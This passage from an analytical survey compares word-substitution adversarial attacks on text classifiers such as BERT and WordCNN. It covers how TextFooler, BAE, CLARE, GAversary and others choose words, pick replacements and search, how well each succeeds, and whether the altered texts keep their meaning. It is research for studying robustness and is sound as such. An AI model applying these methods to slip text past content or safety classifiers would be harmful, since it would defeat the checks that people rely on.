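TextFooler's ranking depends only on the victim classifier, at least until it removes stop words, while PWWS's ranking also depends on the synonym list. This affects what we can learn from the words each attack changes. If PWWS often changes adjectives first, the reason might be that the classifier relies on adjectives or that adjectives have more useful synonyms.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) replaces each word in turn with the mask token that BERT saw in pre-training. It ranks the words by how much this lowers the logit, the raw score before the softmax turns it into a probability. It then works through only a fixed percentage of the words, starting with the highest-ranked, which limits how much of the text it can change.

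Deleting a word and masking it measure slightly different things. Deleting "very" from "not very good" puts "not" next to "good", so the change in a WordCNN's score reflects both the loss of "very" and the new phrase its filters process. A mask or unknown-word token keeps the neighbouring words in place, though the token may be unusual input for a classifier that was fine-tuned without it. A word's importance score therefore depends on more than the word's content.

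An attacker who has the victim's weights can avoid testing words one by one. A single forward and backward pass gives a gradient for every word's vector, and the attack ranks the words by the length of these gradients. The length shows how sensitive the victim is to a word but not which direction of change would worsen its prediction. Roth and colleagues cite an earlier comparison that found gradient, deletion and unknown-word rankings about equally effective.

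A2T, an attack from 2021, ranks words by gradient and takes its replacements from counter-fitted vectors. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) lists it among black-box attacks, even though it needs gradients. In the paper's tests against BERT on MR, A2T used about 18 queries per review, compared with 63 for BAE, which ranks words by the effect of deleting them.

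### Where the replacement words come from

PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. According to *Semantic Stealth* (2024), PWWS replaces a named entity with another of the same type, such as one city with another. This keeps the grammar but can change the facts. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) presents an attack that gets its synonyms from a large language model and leaves names and pronouns unchanged, since changing them often alters the meaning or breaks the grammar.

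PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, which has few for many words. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, found that PWWS failed against BERT on most texts and attributed this to its short lists of candidate words. The particle swarm attack (PSO) uses HowNet instead. HowNet describes each word by its sememes, the smallest units of meaning, and the attack can replace a word with another that has the same sememes. In an example from Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, the candidates for "love" in "I love this movie" are "like" and "favor", and those for "movie" are "film" and "picture".

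Word vectors give longer lists of candidate substitutes, because every word has neighbours. These can include antonyms and, as Roth and colleagues point out, related words such as "English" and "Australian". Counter-fitting removes many of them, but names remain a problem. Singh and colleagues saw attacks replace "Melbourne" with other Australian cities.

Three attacks from 2020 get their candidate substitutes from a masked language model, though they use it in different ways. Such a model is trained to fill in missing words, as BERT was in pre-training.

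BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) masks a word and takes BERT's 50 most likely predictions for the gap as candidate replacements. It keeps those that have the same part of speech as the original word and leave the sentence similarity at 0.8 or more. BAE can also insert a new word by adding a mask next to an existing word and filling it. Its four modes are replacing a word, inserting one, doing either, and doing both at the same position. It ranks and chooses words much as TextFooler does.

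BERT-Attack leaves the original word in the sentence when it uses BERT to predict replacements. Li, Ma and colleagues argue that if the attack hides "cat" in "I like the cat", nothing in the remaining text indicates that the missing word was "cat" and not "dog". With the full sentence as input, the predictions for that position stay closer to the original word. This also takes little computation, since one pass through BERT gives candidates for every position.

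When BERT splits a rare word into pieces, BERT-Attack combines the predictions for each piece. A word of three pieces with 50 predictions each gives 50³ = 125,000 combinations. BERT-Attack ranks these by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model, and keeps the lowest-scoring ones.

CLARE, an attack by Li, Zhang and colleagues, uses a smaller version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to propose candidate tokens. A candidate needs a probability above 0.005 in its context, and the new sentence needs a similarity above 0.7 to the original. On average, 42 of the model's 50,265 tokens pass both tests. CLARE can replace a word, insert one, or merge two neighbouring words into one, such as "New York" into "York". It merges words only within noun phrases because the results are more grammatical.

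### Why synonym lists and language models fail differently

Garg and Ramakrishnan give an example of each problem. In "The restaurant service was poor", a list of synonyms may suggest "broke" for "poor". The two words are synonyms when they mean having no money, but the list doesn't show which sense the sentence uses. In "the food was good", a masked language model may suggest "bad", which fits the sentence but reverses its meaning.

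Synonym lists suggest replacements for a word without taking the sentence into account, so their mistakes tend to sound strange. In BAE and CLARE, a masked language model predicts replacements from the surrounding text without seeing the original word. Its mistakes tend to sound natural but change the meaning, because many words can fill a gap in a review equally well and the model was pre-trained to predict likely words, regardless of what the missing word meant.

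Substitutions can also cause less extreme shifts in meaning. In one of Garg and Ramakrishnan's examples, BAE changes "Our server was great" to "Our server was decent". "Decent" is still praise, but weaker, so a lower positive score would be reasonable.

BERT-Attack keeps the original word visible to BERT, which reduces the problem of substitutes that change the meaning. For sentiment tasks, Li, Ma and colleagues also filter out antonyms with a dictionary, but they acknowledge that some candidates are still antonyms or unrelated words. They don't use this filter for news topics, where the risk is smaller because changing "good harvest" to "bad harvest" doesn't change an article's topic. An antonym can therefore make a film review example invalid but leave the correct label unchanged on AG News.

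The sentence-similarity check doesn't reliably catch antonyms either. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* cites earlier work that found the Universal Sentence Encoder insensitive to them, and uses the encoder mainly to catch malformed output from its language model.

Some attacks combine the two sources. The genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues takes neighbours from counter-fitted vectors and uses a language model to remove those that don't fit the context. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020), this removes about 65% of the candidates on average.

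Li, Zhang and colleagues similarly added a small GPT-2 language model to TextFooler to reject words that sound out of place. The texts became more fluent, but the success rate fell by more than half on both Yelp and AG News. One explanation is that many of TextFooler's successes depend on words that clash with their context. But the filter also leaves the attack with fewer candidates, which alone would lower the success rate. Separating the two effects would require removing the same number of candidates at random.

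### Searching for a combination

Greedy search never revisits a choice. In the invented review, changing only "clumsy" to "inept" might flip the label. TextFooler would not find this substitution because deleting "clumsy" raises the positive score, which puts the word last in the ranking. The attack succeeds by changing two other words before it reaches "clumsy".

CLARE avoids this mistake by ranking edits instead of words. It finds the most damaging edit at each position of the original text, then applies these edits from most to least damaging. This takes many queries. A 20-word review has up to 60 possible edits, three per position. With 42 candidates for each, CLARE makes about 2,500 queries before the first change, or somewhat fewer because it merges only noun phrases. It also scores each edit on the original text, so it doesn't account for how edits affect each other.

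Liu and colleagues tested whether a replacement always helps the attack less once other words have changed, a property called submodularity. If it held, there would be a mathematical limit on how far greedy search could fall short of the best combination. They checked 300 texts from three datasets and found that it held for only one.

This is only a limited problem for greedy search, because a single exception in a text, however small, is enough to break the property. In one example, swapping in the word "get" raised the negative score by about 3 millionths on its own and by about 5 millionths after "cinema" had replaced another word. The result shows that replacements often reinforce each other, but not that the effect is usually large enough to flip a label.

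Some of the texts that resist TextFooler have adversarial versions among its candidate replacements, but its greedy search doesn't find them. Liu and colleagues built an attack with a local search that can add a replacement, undo one, or exchange one for another at each step. With TextFooler's own candidates, it flipped BERT's label on 93% of the MR reviews they used, compared with 79% for greedy search, though it needed almost five times as many queries.

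Beam search is closer to greedy search. At each step, it keeps the b best partly altered texts, where b is the beam width, and extends all of them. With b = 2, the attack on the invented review would keep the versions with "wondrous" and "splendid" and try the candidates for "rescued" in both. With b = 1, beam search is the same as greedy search.

The genetic attack keeps a population of altered texts. In each generation it scores every text by how close it brings the classifier to the wrong label, then picks parents at random, favoring those with high scores. A child takes each word from one parent or the other, and the attack then changes one more word. If one parent has a substitute for "superb" and the other has one for "rescued", a child can inherit both changes and flip the label even if neither parent did.

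PSO also works with many versions of the text, called particles. Each particle moves towards the best version it has found so far and the best that any particle has found, by copying some of their words. Random changes keep the particles from all converging on the same version.

Both methods can recover from a bad early choice, but they need many queries. On SST-2, a dataset of short film reviews, PSO averaged 1,642 queries per text against BERT, while local search averaged 344 and succeeded about as often. Under a fixed query limit, a text may survive an attack only because the search ran out of queries, so its survival is weak evidence that its words or structure make it hard to attack.

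### Two attacks from 2026

In June 2026, Singh and colleagues introduced GAversary, a genetic attack that changes how the older design chooses words and which replacements it allows.

GAversary stores each altered text as a list of positions and new words. For "green grapes are very tasty", one list might replace "grapes" with "apples" and "very" with "highly". Each list in the first population starts with up to five random replacements. The attack then combines pairs of lists, taking each replacement with a probability of 50%, and adds a new replacement to each resulting list. It doesn't rank words by importance, so every word except the stop words has the same chance of changing. Singh and colleagues chose this to keep the search from getting stuck early on a few words.

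To find a replacement, GAversary hides the chosen word and uses up to four words on either side to estimate a vector for the gap. It takes the words with the nearest counter-fitted vectors as candidates and keeps the one that moves the victim model's prediction furthest towards the wrong label. In principle, this combines a masked model's use of context with the small amount of computation that word vectors need.

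The published examples cast some doubt on how much the context contributes. In a review that mentions "some of the figures from the real-life story", GAversary replaced "figures" with "numerals". The review is about people, so this is a typical mistake of a synonym list. Other replacements, such as "final" with "ultimate" and "unclear" with "nebulous", are also close synonyms of the hidden word. It would be surprising for GAversary to choose close synonyms so often if it used only the words around the gap. It also replaced "the" with "per" several times, although "the" is on the list of stop words it's supposed to skip, so the paper's description may not match the code exactly. The paper also gives two population sizes, 60 in the text and 20 in the table of settings.

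GAversary also drops the part-of-speech and sentence-similarity constraints. Singh and colleagues report that it lowered accuracy more than BAE and A2T did, and they credit the genetic search. But GAversary changed more words, nearly twice as many on MR, and could use replacements that BAE's checks would have rejected, so the looser constraints may account for some of the larger drop in accuracy.

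In *OASIS* (August 2026), Chen, Xiao and Liang combine existing attacks rather than introduce a new substitution rule. They start from seven attacks that use only the victim's predicted label, and search for the best order in which to run three of them. They ran this search once, with BERT as the victim and 100 MR reviews that it had classified correctly, aiming for a high success rate and a low perturbation rate. They then used the resulting chain unchanged for all other datasets and victims.

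The chain begins with HQAAttack, which starts from an altered text that already fools the victim and revises it to be closer to the original. VIWHard runs next. It trains its own model to predict which words matter, so it can choose them without querying the victim, and takes replacements from a masked language model. The last attack, TextHacker, learns which words matter by tracking which earlier edits flipped the label. Each attack starts again from the original text and uses the queries remaining from a shared limit of 1,000. The chain stops as soon as one attack finds a text that flips the label, changes at most 10% of the words and has a sentence similarity of at least 0.9.

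Chen and colleagues call it impractical to test every chain and use a genetic algorithm to search for a good one. But seven attacks in three places give only 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 chains, while their settings (30 chains over 10 generations) allow about 300 evaluations. Testing all 210 would have taken no more evaluations and would have shown for certain which chain was best on those 100 reviews.

The attacks succeed on different texts. Against a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model, a chain of the three attacks that did best individually worked less well than the OASIS chain, because those three succeeded on more of the same texts. A weaker attack can therefore add more to a chain if it flips texts that the others can't. This complicates any claim that some texts are easier to attack than others. If short reviews flip more often under TextFooler, for example, it would be worth checking whether they also do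 so under an attack that searches differently.

The table below compares the ten attacks. Only BAE and CLARE can change the number of words in a text, and none can change the word order.

| Attack | What it sees | Candidates | Constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Scores | Up to 50 neighbours in counter-fitted vectors | Part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, by deletion |
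| PWWS | Scores | WordNet synonyms, names of the same type | None further | Greedy, by saliency and best synonym |
| BERT-Attack | Scores | BERT's predictions with the word visible | Share of words changed, antonym filter for sentiment | Greedy, by masking |
| BAE | Scores | BERT's predictions for a gap, including insertions | Part of speech for replacements, sentence similarity | Greedy, by deletion |
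| CLARE | Scores | RoBERTa's predictions for a gap, including insertions and merges | Probability in context, sentence similarity | Greedy, by most damaging edit |
| A2T | Gradients and scores | Counter-fitted vectors | Sentence similarity | Greedy, by gradient |
| Genetic attack (Alzantot and colleagues) | Scores | Counter-fitted vectors | Share of words changed, vector distance, fit with context | Genetic algorithm |
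| PSO | Scores | HowNet words with the same sememes | None further | Particle swarm |
| GAversary | Scores | Counter-fitted vectors near an estimate for the gap | Stop words only | Genetic algorithm, random choice of words |
| OASIS | Labels | Those of the three attacks in its chain | At most 10% of words changed, sentence similarity | HQAAttack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker |

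## What the attacks achieve against each classifier

In the original TextFooler experiments from 2019, Jin and colleagues ran the same attack under the same rules on WordCNN and BERT, using 1,000 randomly chosen test texts per dataset. The accuracies before the attack therefore differ slightly from those on the full test sets.

| Dataset | WordCNN accuracy, before → after | Words changed | BERT accuracy, before → after | Words changed |
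|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 78.0% → 2.8% | 14.3% | 86.0% → 11.5% | 16.7% |
| IMDB | 89.2% → 0.0% | 3.5% | 90.9% → 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Yelp | 93.8% → 1.1% | 8.3% | 97.0% → 6.6% | 13.9% |
| AG News | 91.5% → 1.5% | 15.2% | 94.2% → 12.5% | 22.0% |

TextFooler's success rate was 96% to 100% against WordCNN and 85% to 93% against BERT. WordCNN got every IMDB review in the sample wrong after TextFooler changed about seven or eight words in a review of average length. On every dataset, TextFooler had to change more words and use more queries to fool BERT than WordCNN. An IMDB review took 1,134 queries on average against BERT and 524 against WordCNN.

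Jin and colleagues also tested whether the altered texts that fooled one classifier would fool the other, and on IMDB most did not. BERT correctly labelled 90.2% of the reviews that had fooled WordCNN, which is close to its accuracy on unaltered reviews. WordCNN correctly labelled 84.1% of the reviews that had fooled BERT. This is hard to explain from the altered text alone, since the same text fools one classifier and not the other. Part of the reason is probably that TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips. The finished text is then only just misclassified by the classifier under attack, and there is no particular reason for another classifier to misclassify it too.

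### Three attacks compared in 2026

Singh and colleagues ran BAE, A2T and their own GAversary against the WordCNN and BERT classifiers that come with the TextAttack library. The table gives accuracy after each attack, with the success rate calculated from it in brackets.

| Dataset and victim | Before | BAE | A2T | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, WordCNN | 76.83% | 27.58% (64%) | 44.28% (42%) | 5.82% (92%) |
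| MR, BERT | 84.24% | 36.49% (57%) | 59.76% (29%) | 19.51% (77%) |
| AG News, WordCNN | 91.57% | 73.93% (19%) | 82.22% (10%) | 56.89% (38%) |
| AG News, BERT | 95.14% | 81.55% (14%) | 82.86% (13%) | 73.17% (23%) |

BERT resisted the attacks better than WordCNN in five of the six comparisons, and both classifiers resisted far better on news topics (AG News) than on one-sentence film reviews (MR). GAversary, the least constrained of the three attacks, flipped 92% of WordCNN's correct labels on MR but only 38% on AG News. Several other studies found both patterns, but each has exceptions.

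### Where BERT does no better

A2T on AG News is the exception in the table. It flipped 12.9% of BERT's correct labels and 10.2% of WordCNN's, but BERT still finished about half a percentage point more accurate because it had started higher. WordCNN is therefore more robust here if measured by the share of labels flipped, but not if measured by accuracy after the attack.

Garg and Ramakrishnan found more exceptions when they introduced BAE. They attacked both classifiers on seven datasets with TextFooler and BAE. The table below gives accuracies in per cent, and its BAE columns are for the version that only replaces words.

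| Dataset | WordCNN before | After TextFooler | After BAE | BERT before | After TextFooler | After BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (sentiment) | 82 | 42 | 16 | 96 | 30 | 36 |
| Yelp (sentiment) | 85 | 36 | 23 | 95 | 27 | 31 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 81 | 31 | 23 | 85 | 32 | 46 |
| MR (sentiment) | 76.66 | 21.18 | 20.81 | 85.28 | 30.74 | 44.05 |
| MPQA (polarity of opinions) | 89.06 | 48.77 | 44.43 | 90.66 | 36.23 | 43.87 |
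| Subj (subjective or objective) | 91.3 | 58.9 | 51.0 | 97.0 | 69.5 | 77.2 |
| TREC (type of question) | 93.2 | 47.6 | 29.6 | 97.6 | 42.8 | 37.2 |

TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy below WordCNN's on Amazon, Yelp, MPQA and TREC, although BERT was more accurate on all four before the attack. I would not put much weight on the Amazon and Yelp results. Their accuracies are all whole percentages, which suggests samples of about 100 texts, so the Yelp gap would be about nine reviews. The published IMDB and Yelp examples are also single sentences, so the texts tested were probably not the long reviews that Jin and colleagues used. I would give more weight to the MPQA result, because the gap is 12.5 points and the sample must be larger.

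BERT withstood BAE better than WordCNN did on every dataset except MPQA, where the two were almost level. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest a reason why BAE is sometimes weaker than TextFooler against BERT. BAE takes its replacement words from a pre-trained BERT, and the victim was fine-tuned from the same weights, so words that the first model rates as likely may do little to change the second model's predictions. They did not test this, but if they are right, BAE is a less demanding test for BERT than for WordCNN, and the BAE columns in both tables exaggerate BERT's advantage.

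The search method matters too. *Less is More* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is mostly about word frequencies, but it also reports attacks on undefended classifiers with TextFooler, PWWS and the local search attack that can undo or exchange earlier replacements.

| Dataset and victim | Before | PWWS | TextFooler | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 88.7% | 2.3% | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| IMDB, BERT | 94.1% | 34.7% | 36.2% | 3.5% |
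| AG News, CNN | 92.0% | 57.2% | 54.5% | 52.1% |
| AG News, BERT | 94.7% | 71.8% | 70.1% | 50.2% |

After the two greedy attacks, BERT scored 15 to 32 points higher than the CNN. After local search, it scored only 1.5 points higher on IMDB and slightly lower on AG News.

So a good part of BERT's advantage here seems to be that greedy search works badly on it, since TextFooler missed adversarial versions of the texts that did exist. One plausible reason is that each pooled value in a CNN comes from one short window, so the effect of changing two distant words is fairly predictable from the effect of changing each alone. In BERT, every word's vector depends on all the others, so a ranking based on deleting one word at a time is a worse guide. Lu and colleagues did not test this reason. Poor search also can't explain all of BERT's advantage, because GAversary tries many combinations too and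 still left BERT 14 points ahead of WordCNN on MR.

### News topics and film reviews

TextFooler's own results are the clearest exception to the second pattern. Its success rate against BERT was 87% on both MR and AG News, and against WordCNN it was slightly higher on AG News (98%) than on MR (96%). To fool BERT, however, it changed 22.0% of the words in a news item, compared with 16.7% in an MR review, and average sentence similarity was lower for news (0.57) than for reviews (0.65). News items were harder to attack, but TextFooler's rules allowed it to make up for this by changing more words.

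Under tighter limits, TextFooler left BERT more accurate on news than on film reviews. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) set common limits for several attacks to compare defences fairly. TextFooler could change up to 30% of the words in a news item but only 10% in an IMDB review, with a minimum similarity of 0.84. Despite the looser limit on news, undefended BERT kept an accuracy of 19.1% on AG News, compared with 10.3% on IMDB.

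AG News may be harder to attack than MR because more of its words carry the label. I think this is likelier than an effect of news as such, since in Garg and Ramakrishnan's tests the hardest dataset to attack was Subj, which contains film-related sentences and no news topics. TREC questions were also harder to attack than most of the sentiment datasets. A report on a football match mentions teams, goals and a league, and a near-synonym of any of these usually still belongs to sport, while a one-sentence review may depend on a single adjective. That would make content the cause, but comparing MR with AG News can't confirm it, because the two datasets also differ in text length and number of labels.

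### How TextFooler leaves WordCNN at 1.5% or at 54.5%

In Jin and colleagues' paper, TextFooler reduced WordCNN's accuracy on AG News to 1.5%. In Lu and colleagues' paper, an attack of the same name reduced the accuracy of the same kind of network on the same dataset to only 54.5%. BERT's accuracy fell to 12.5% in the first paper and 70.1% in the second. The classifiers were about equally accurate before the attack, so clean accuracy does not predict the difference.

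The two papers probably got different results because they used different lists of replacement words. Jin and colleagues allowed up to 50 neighbours per word. Lu and colleagues say they used the same substitution set for all defences, following the setup of *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*. The 2020 version of that paper builds its sets from each word's eight nearest neighbours, filtered with counter-fitted vectors. Lu and colleagues don't give the size of their sets. Their wording implies, but doesn't state, that the attacks could use only words from those sets.

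| Study | Candidates per word | AG News, CNN | AG News, BERT | IMDB, CNN | IMDB, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Up to 50 | 1.5% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| Li, Xu and colleagues | Up to 50 | not tested | 19.1% | not tested | 10.3% |
| Lu and colleagues | Probably up to 8 | 54.5% | 70.1% | 5.8% | 36.2% |

The middle row supports this explanation. Li, Xu and colleagues trained a different BERT and added their own limits, yet with 50 candidates their result was close to that of Jin and colleagues and about 50 points below that of Lu and colleagues on AG News. When they lengthened the candidate lists, BERT's after-attack accuracy kept falling until it levelled off at around 50 words.

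The Dirichlet paper contains a similar comparison for a CNN. A genetic attack reduced the CNN's accuracy on AG News to 12.1%, or to 46.0% with the language-model filter, which removes most of the candidates. On IMDB the filter made little difference (2.0% without it and 4.2% with it). The gap between Jin's and Lu's figures is also much smaller for IMDB. With eight candidates per word, an average IMDB review still allows about 1,700 single-word changes, compared with about 340 for a news item, so a short candidate list restricts the attack much less on IMDB.

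But the list can't account for every difference. On AG News, PWWS reduced the Dirichlet paper's CNN to 35.0% accuracy and Lu and colleagues' CNN to 57.2%, although Lu and colleagues say they followed the Dirichlet paper. On IMDB, the Dirichlet paper's CNN kept the higher accuracy, 18.1% against 2.3%. If the candidate sets were the same, then differences in how the two teams trained their CNNs changed accuracy under attack by around 20 points in either direction.

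A longer list of candidates also contains poorer matches. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) lists 30 candidates for "Sets" from counter-fitted vectors. They include "Establishes" and "Determines", but also "Gambling", "Toys" and the French word "Jeu". Some of the 53-point gap between the two WordCNN results may therefore come from words that readers would not accept as synonyms.

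The form of the classifier's output can affect an attack's success as much as the candidate replacement words do. Li, Xu and colleagues tested SAFER, a defence that classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and combines the results. With BERT on AG News, accuracy under TextFooler was 31.8% when the defence averaged the scores and 78.6% when it took a majority vote. The votes were often nearly unanimous, so changing one word barely changed the score and gave TextFooler little information to guide its search. Li, Xu and colleagues advise against using voting to show that a defence works, because the gain may come from hiding information from the attack.

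After-attack accuracy is therefore not a fixed property of BERT or WordCNN. The ranking of the two classifiers is more stable. Under TextFooler, BERT kept higher accuracy than the CNN on both AG News and IMDB in Jin's and Lu's experiments, although the two studies' figures differ greatly.

### Pre-training, attention or dataset artefacts

Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that BERT may resist attacks better because it is large and was pre-trained on a huge amount of text. Jin and colleagues observed that classifiers with higher original accuracy are generally harder to attack. BERT fits this pattern, but the pattern doesn't explain its resistance. Self-attention is another possible explanation.

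The Dirichlet paper has some evidence that attention is not a sufficient explanation. It attacked three models on SNLI, a task in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. One model only summed word vectors, another added attention between the two sentences, and the third was BERT.

| Model on SNLI | Before | PWWS | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 80.4% | 20.4% | 6.6% |
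| Attention between sentences | 81.9% | 20.5% | 6.7% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 42.6% | 19.9% |

Adding attention made no difference to robustness, while BERT kept two to three times as much of its accuracy under attack. This result comes from a different task, and attention between two sentences differs from BERT's twelve layers of self-attention within a text. Still, it fits pre-training or size as the source of BERT's robustness better than attention alone.

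In 2021, Li, Liu and colleagues, in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, looked at the question through a different kind of attack. A universal adversarial text is a short string, three words in their experiments, that pushes a classifier towards a chosen wrong label when an attacker puts it in front of any text. The attack starts with arbitrary words and improves them one slot at a time. For each slot it looks for the vocabulary word whose vector e minimises

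e · ∇L

where L is the classifier's error with respect to the chosen wrong label and ∇L its gradient at that slot. A lower value means that, to a first approximation, the word moves the prediction closer to the wrong label. The search excluded sentiment words, since putting "terrible" in front of a review would be too easy.

Li, Liu and colleagues trained a small CNN and a model with one self-attention layer, each with four kinds of word vectors. The table gives the percentage of texts from other classes that each classifier assigned to the target class under a standard version of the attack that uses real data.

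| Word vectors | SST-2, CNN / attention | Yelp, CNN / attention | AG News, CNN / attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not pre-trained | 100 / 43 | 100 / 15 | 100 / 2 |
| GloVe | 100 / 100 | 91 / 97 | 88 / 0 |
| FastText | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98 | 100 / 10 |
| BERT, not fine-tuned | 25 / 16 | 24 / 10 | 4 / 0 |

The first row looks like strong evidence for attention. Three words were enough to control the CNN completely. This is consistent with how max-pooling works, and it bears out Jacovi and colleagues' suspicion that strange inserted phrases could mislead a CNN.

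The next two rows, however, show that pre-training doesn't protect a classifier by default, and here it often made classifiers easier to fool. These rows use GloVe and FastText, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. With either of them, the attention model was as easy to fool as the CNN on both sentiment datasets, though not on AG News. Li, Liu and colleagues found that the inserted strings often worked on other models that shared the same pre-trained vectors, which suggests that the weakness lies partly in the vectors. Jin and colleagues' WordCNN also used GloVe vectors.

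Vectors from BERT, which do depend on the sentence, protected both models, and they helped the CNN about as much as replacing it with the attention model did. But these vectors come from pre-trained self-attention layers, so this row isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart. Some of the remaining successes may not be due to the attack, because the measure also counts texts that the classifier would have wrongly assigned to the target class anyway.

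Li, Liu and colleagues' preferred explanation is that CNNs rely more on dataset artefacts, words that happen to occur mostly in one class of the training data. They measured this with pointwise mutual information,

PMI(w, y) = log [ p(w, y) / (p(w) p(y)) ]

which is high when the word w occurs in class y more often than chance would predict. Many of the words that fooled the CNN were of this kind. On Yelp, where the target was the negative class, they included "Slowest" (117 occurrences, all in negative reviews) and "disrespected" (216 of 217). On AG News, where the target was business, one was "hellip", the HTML code for an ellipsis, with all 80 occurrences in business stories. The corresponding string for the attention model on Yelp included "restrain", with only 8 of its 41 occurrences in negative reviews.

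A further check used each of the five words with the highest PMI on SST-2 to attack the models. Success rates ranged from 10% to 50% against the CNN and were all zero against the attention model. The test is weak because any word that occurs only in the target class gets the maximum PMI, even if it occurs once, so thousands of words can tie for first place. "Hellip" ranks 13,187th on AG News even though it appears only in business stories. The top five words may therefore have been rare ones that no classifier had learned much about.

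The artefact explanation still fits what a CNN does. It is an explanation based on content, in which the classifier has learned that certain words go with certain labels, regardless of how the sentence uses them. It bears only indirectly on TextFooler, because universal texts add words while TextFooler replaces them, and because the attention model in these experiments had one layer while BERT has twelve. A more direct test would run one substitution attack, with the same candidates and a search that can revise its choices, against two copies of BERT's architecture, one with pre-trained weights and one trained only on the labelled texts. If both resisted equally well, pre-training could not be the reason for BERT's resistance, and if the copy without pre-training failed as easily as WordCNN, attention alone could not be the reason.

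## Whether the altered text keeps its meaning and grammar

All the success rates so far depend on the assumption that the original label still fits the altered text. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes ten randomly chosen TextFooler attacks on a BERT film-review classifier, and the assumption looks doubtful in one of them. The review called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable", and BERT rated it negative with 83.9% confidence. TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just", and BERT rated the result positive with 99.8% confidence. A reader could fairly take the new version as praise, in which case the positive label is correct and the attack did not expose a weakness in BERT.

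Attacks that change a text's meaning also distort any study of which features matter. When swapping one word reverses a review's sentiment, a changed prediction shows only that the classifier responds to the text's meaning, though it looks like strong evidence that content makes attacks succeed.

Jin and colleagues claimed that TextFooler preserves meaning, grammar and the label readers would choose. Later researchers tested these properties separately and got very different results for each.

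### Four kinds of constraint

Morris and colleagues sort the constraints on an altered text into four categories and argue that which ones apply depends on the attacker's purpose. They illustrate each category with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | What it requires | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "summer's day" becomes "winter's day" |
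| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | "compare" becomes "compares" |
| Overlap | The two texts share most of their characters | "compare" becomes "conpp$haaare" |
| Non-suspicion | Readers don't suspect that anyone altered the text | "Shall I" becomes "Am I gonna" |

Someone disguising a plagiarised essay needs the altered text to be grammatical, but people who share an illegal copy of a document may not care that it looks altered.

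The semantic constraint is meant to preserve the correct label, but an edit can keep the meaning and change the label, or the reverse. If the task is to tell Modern English from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the label. If the task is to classify news by topic, changing "good harvest" to "bad harvest" changes the meaning but keeps the label. The examples that Singh and colleagues published in 2026 for GAversary, BAE and A2T include several awkward cases. The verdicts in this table are judgements, and readers may disagree with some of them.

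| Edit | Correct label | Meaning | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAversary: "over the screen" to "over per screen" | Same | Recoverable | Broken |
| Several attacks: "Melbourne" to another Australian city | Same topic | A fact is now false | Intact |
| A2T: a bill passed on "Wednesday" to "Thursday" | Same topic | A fact is now false | Intact |
| BAE: "mr . shyamalan" to "love . shyamalan" | Same | Garbled | Broken |
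| BAE: a "powerful" piece of filmmaking to a "short" one | Arguable | Praise is gone | Intact |

The city swap breaks the semantic constraint, but a classifier that changes a story's topic because of it has still made a mistake, probably because it learned to link particular cities with particular topics. Replacing "powerful" with "short" produces far more natural text than "per screen" does, but it is weaker evidence of a classifier error because it removes much of what made the review positive.

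### What readers make of the substitutions

Morris and colleagues attacked BERT with TextFooler on IMDB, Yelp and MR, and an older recurrent network with the genetic attack on IMDB. They took 100 successful examples from each combination and had ten crowdworkers compare each altered text with its original and rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had set.

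Earlier evaluations had been more favorable, partly because researchers had often asked how similar two texts were. People tend to call texts similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning differs. The evaluations were also small. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, counted two human judges for TextFooler's original evaluation and three for BERT-Attack's.

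Morris and colleagues checked grammar with LanguageTool, a rule-based checker. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people seldom make, such as "a" or "an" before a plural, which appeared 20 times in the original texts of 3,115 examples and 294 times in the altered ones. In one example, "a grating, emaciated flick" became "a grates, lanky flick".

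In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues had workers judge single substitutions instead of whole texts. They attacked BERT on AG News and short Yelp reviews, then showed workers 100 substitutions from each of four attacks, with the changed word highlighted in a short fragment of the text. Five workers rated each substitution from 1 to 7 on how well it preserved the meaning.

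| Attack | Average rating | Substitutions rated above 5 ("somewhat agree") | Estimated share of valid examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | About 4% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | Slightly less |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | Under 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | About 1% |

The last column is the basis of their estimate that 96% to 99% of the examples fail to preserve meaning. They count an example as valid only if every substitution in it is valid. If a share q of substitutions preserves meaning, and p(i) is the share of successful examples that change i words, then

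P(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) · qⁱ

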